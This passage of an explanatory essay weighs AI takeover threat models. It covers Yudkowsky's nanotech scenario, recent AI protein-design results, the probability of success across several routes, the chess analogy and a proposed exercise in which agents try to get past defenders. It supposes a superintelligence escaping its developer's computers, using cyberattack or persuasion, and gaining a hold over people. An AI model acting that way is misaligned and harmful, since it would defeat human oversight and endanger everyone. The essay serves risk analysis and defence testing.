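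The timetable is the least plausible part. An AI may be able to do 19,000 years of thinking in a week, but it can't fit that many years of experiments into the same week. If each experiment takes a day, it can learn from only seven rounds. To keep to the schedule, it has to predict the results of nearly all the other experiments it would need.

Critics of the scenario doubted that any computer could do this, because simulating a machine of millions of atoms from the laws of physics takes an astronomical amount of computing. DeepMind's AlphaFold showed in 2020 that this objection was weaker than it looked. It predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements do, by learning from proteins whose shapes were known rather than simulating the forces on every atom.

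However, people had spent decades working out protein shapes in laboratories, and AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 of them. No similar collection exists for nanomachines, because nobody has made any. An AI would have to make and test some first, or be much better than AlphaFold at working from basic physics. AlphaFold also shows that predicting a protein's shape can be much easier than the steps meant to follow it. Six years later, there is still no nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky described. However, he was writing about a very fast general intelligence, and AlphaFold does only one thing.

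### What AI can design in 2026

AI has moved from predicting the shapes of natural proteins to designing new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, in about 11 per cent of the designs according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

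Three months earlier, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) had reported a higher rate. At Anthropic, Claude models designed proteins against 16 targets in sessions of 24 to 48 hours, and no human took part in the design decisions. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. One target clumped together and gave no usable result. For the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound. Of the designs Claude ranked first for their target, 49 per cent bound. For a target from a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of the 245 competition entries.

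The figures of 11 and 27 per cent don't show that one company's models are better, because the targets and methods differed. Claude had a 16,000-word guide to running such a project and used existing specialised programs to produce the structures, whereas OpenAI was testing how much a general-purpose model could design by itself. In both cases, AI did work that until recently took experts a good deal of time.

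It is still a long way from an assembler. These proteins have to stick to something, which is useful in a medicine, but the parts of an assembler would also have to move, in the right order and without getting in one another's way. Even getting the parts would take some trial and error. Suppose a machine needs 20 different proteins, and each design works 27 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 work at the first attempt is about four in a trillion. If somebody can test each part separately and try again when it fails, it will take 74 designs on average. The AI therefore can't easily replace laboratory testing with thought until its designs are far more reliable.

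In the Anthropic project, people chose the targets, paid for the computers and ordered the proteins. But AI is starting to do some of the laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks where a model proposed experiments, an automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. The project cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. OpenAI thinks repeated experiments are the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and that automated laboratories can remove it. If these laboratories become common, an AI will need less human help to make things. The laboratories' owners will also have one of the best opportunities to see what an AI is trying to make, if they check the orders they receive.

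Assemblers might therefore arrive sooner than human progress since 1986 would suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction among the results. If assemblers are possible and would take people another 80 years to develop, they might then take AI only a few. Much depends on how far AI can speed up the experiments as well as the thinking. (See "Would there be time to notice and correct a mistake?" for the same problem in AI research.)

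### Some means nobody expects

Someone who believes the argument doesn't have to believe in assemblers. McCullagh's sentence also allowed for some unexpected way of harming people, and Yudkowsky presented his protein scenario only as the best he could think of. A superintelligence, he argued, would look for several routes and take whichever one worked. If each route works or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is:

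P(at least one) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that route i works, and Π means that you multiply the chances that each route fails. If five routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 41 per cent. This is a good reason not to feel safe after finding a flaw in one scenario.

The routes probably aren't independent, however. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people's defences are good enough to stop every route, and that otherwise each route independently has a 20 per cent chance of working. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 34 per cent. If every route depends on the same first step, such as escaping from the developer's computers, and is certain to work after that, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for a single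 route. A failed attempt may also make the next one harder by warning people, or easier by teaching the machine something.

The formula also doesn't show how many steps must succeed within a single route. In its account of the safeguards on GPT-5.6, OpenAI points out that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it can put barriers all along the way. A route with five steps, each with an even chance of success, works only about 3 per cent of the time. With five such routes, the chance that at least one works is 15 per cent, again assuming independence.

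The biggest problem is deciding how many routes to count. Somebody could add 50 routes that nobody can describe, give each a 1 per cent chance, and get a total of about 40 per cent. With 500 such routes, the total would be over 99 per cent. Nobody can know whether 50, 500 or none is the right number, so the total mostly reflects what the person already believed.

People most often mention cyberattack and persuasion, and there is some evidence about both. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk in the company's own safety framework. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on conversations between language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made the models considerably better at changing political opinions, but also less accurate. But changing somebody's opinion slightly is much easier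 than getting them to help a machine against their own interests.

Both could give a machine a hold over people, but neither would replace their work. This matters because the claim is that a machine might not need people, as well as that it could harm them. Suppose that a machine has five possible ways to gain a decisive hold over people and two to replace human industry, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If these chances are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance of gaining the hold and a 19 per cent chance of replacing industry, but only an 8 per cent chance of doing both. A machine that made a mistake, or didn't care whether it survived, could be deadly without replacing human industry. A patient machine might not need a clever way to replace it, because it could wait while people built robots and automated factories for their own reasons.

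### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

A sceptic may object that nobody can test a claim about unspecified means. If chemists proved that assemblers were impossible, a believer could say that the superintelligence would think of something else. The believer could say the same about any other technology, so ruling one out never seems to count against the claim.

Yudkowsky's usual reply is about chess. He couldn't predict which moves Garry Kasparov would make against him, but he could confidently predict that Kasparov would win. In fact, if he knew every move Kasparov would choose, he would be as good a player himself. Chess players can even put a number on such predictions. With the usual Elo ratings, the weaker player's expected score is:

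1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings, a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player who is 800 points weaker can expect about one point in every hundred games, whatever openings the two of them play.

This is a good answer to somebody who refuses to worry until they hear exactly how a superintelligence would win, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence would win. The Elo prediction is reliable because it is based on an enormous number of recorded games, and there are no recorded contests with superintelligences. Chess also gives both sides equal forces. A weaker player who starts with an extra queen and two extra rooks may well beat the best chess program in the world. Against a superintelligence, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. And in noughts and crosses, a careful player can always draw,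 because a cleverer opponent has nothing further to discover.

The physical world is clearly more like chess than noughts and crosses. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Fermi's reactor was running nine years later. So even the leading expert can miss a decisive possibility. But building a bomb took the United States well over 100,000 workers and some of the largest factories in the world. Although the idea was unexpected, anybody who saw the factories would have known that something was happening.

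The claim is also easier to test than the sceptic suggests, at least on a small scale. Before a security exercise, the defenders could list every way they can imagine an AI agent getting past them. The agent would then try, and independent judges would count how often it succeeded and how often it used an unlisted method. If stronger agents increasingly won by unlisted methods, that would be a reason to take unforeseen means more seriously. If the defences held against much stronger agents, even when those agents tried something new, the chess comparison would look less relevant. Researchers could run similar exercises in simulated factories and laboratories. The results would apply more to the agents tested than to a superintelligence, but they would show how often defenders overlook something.
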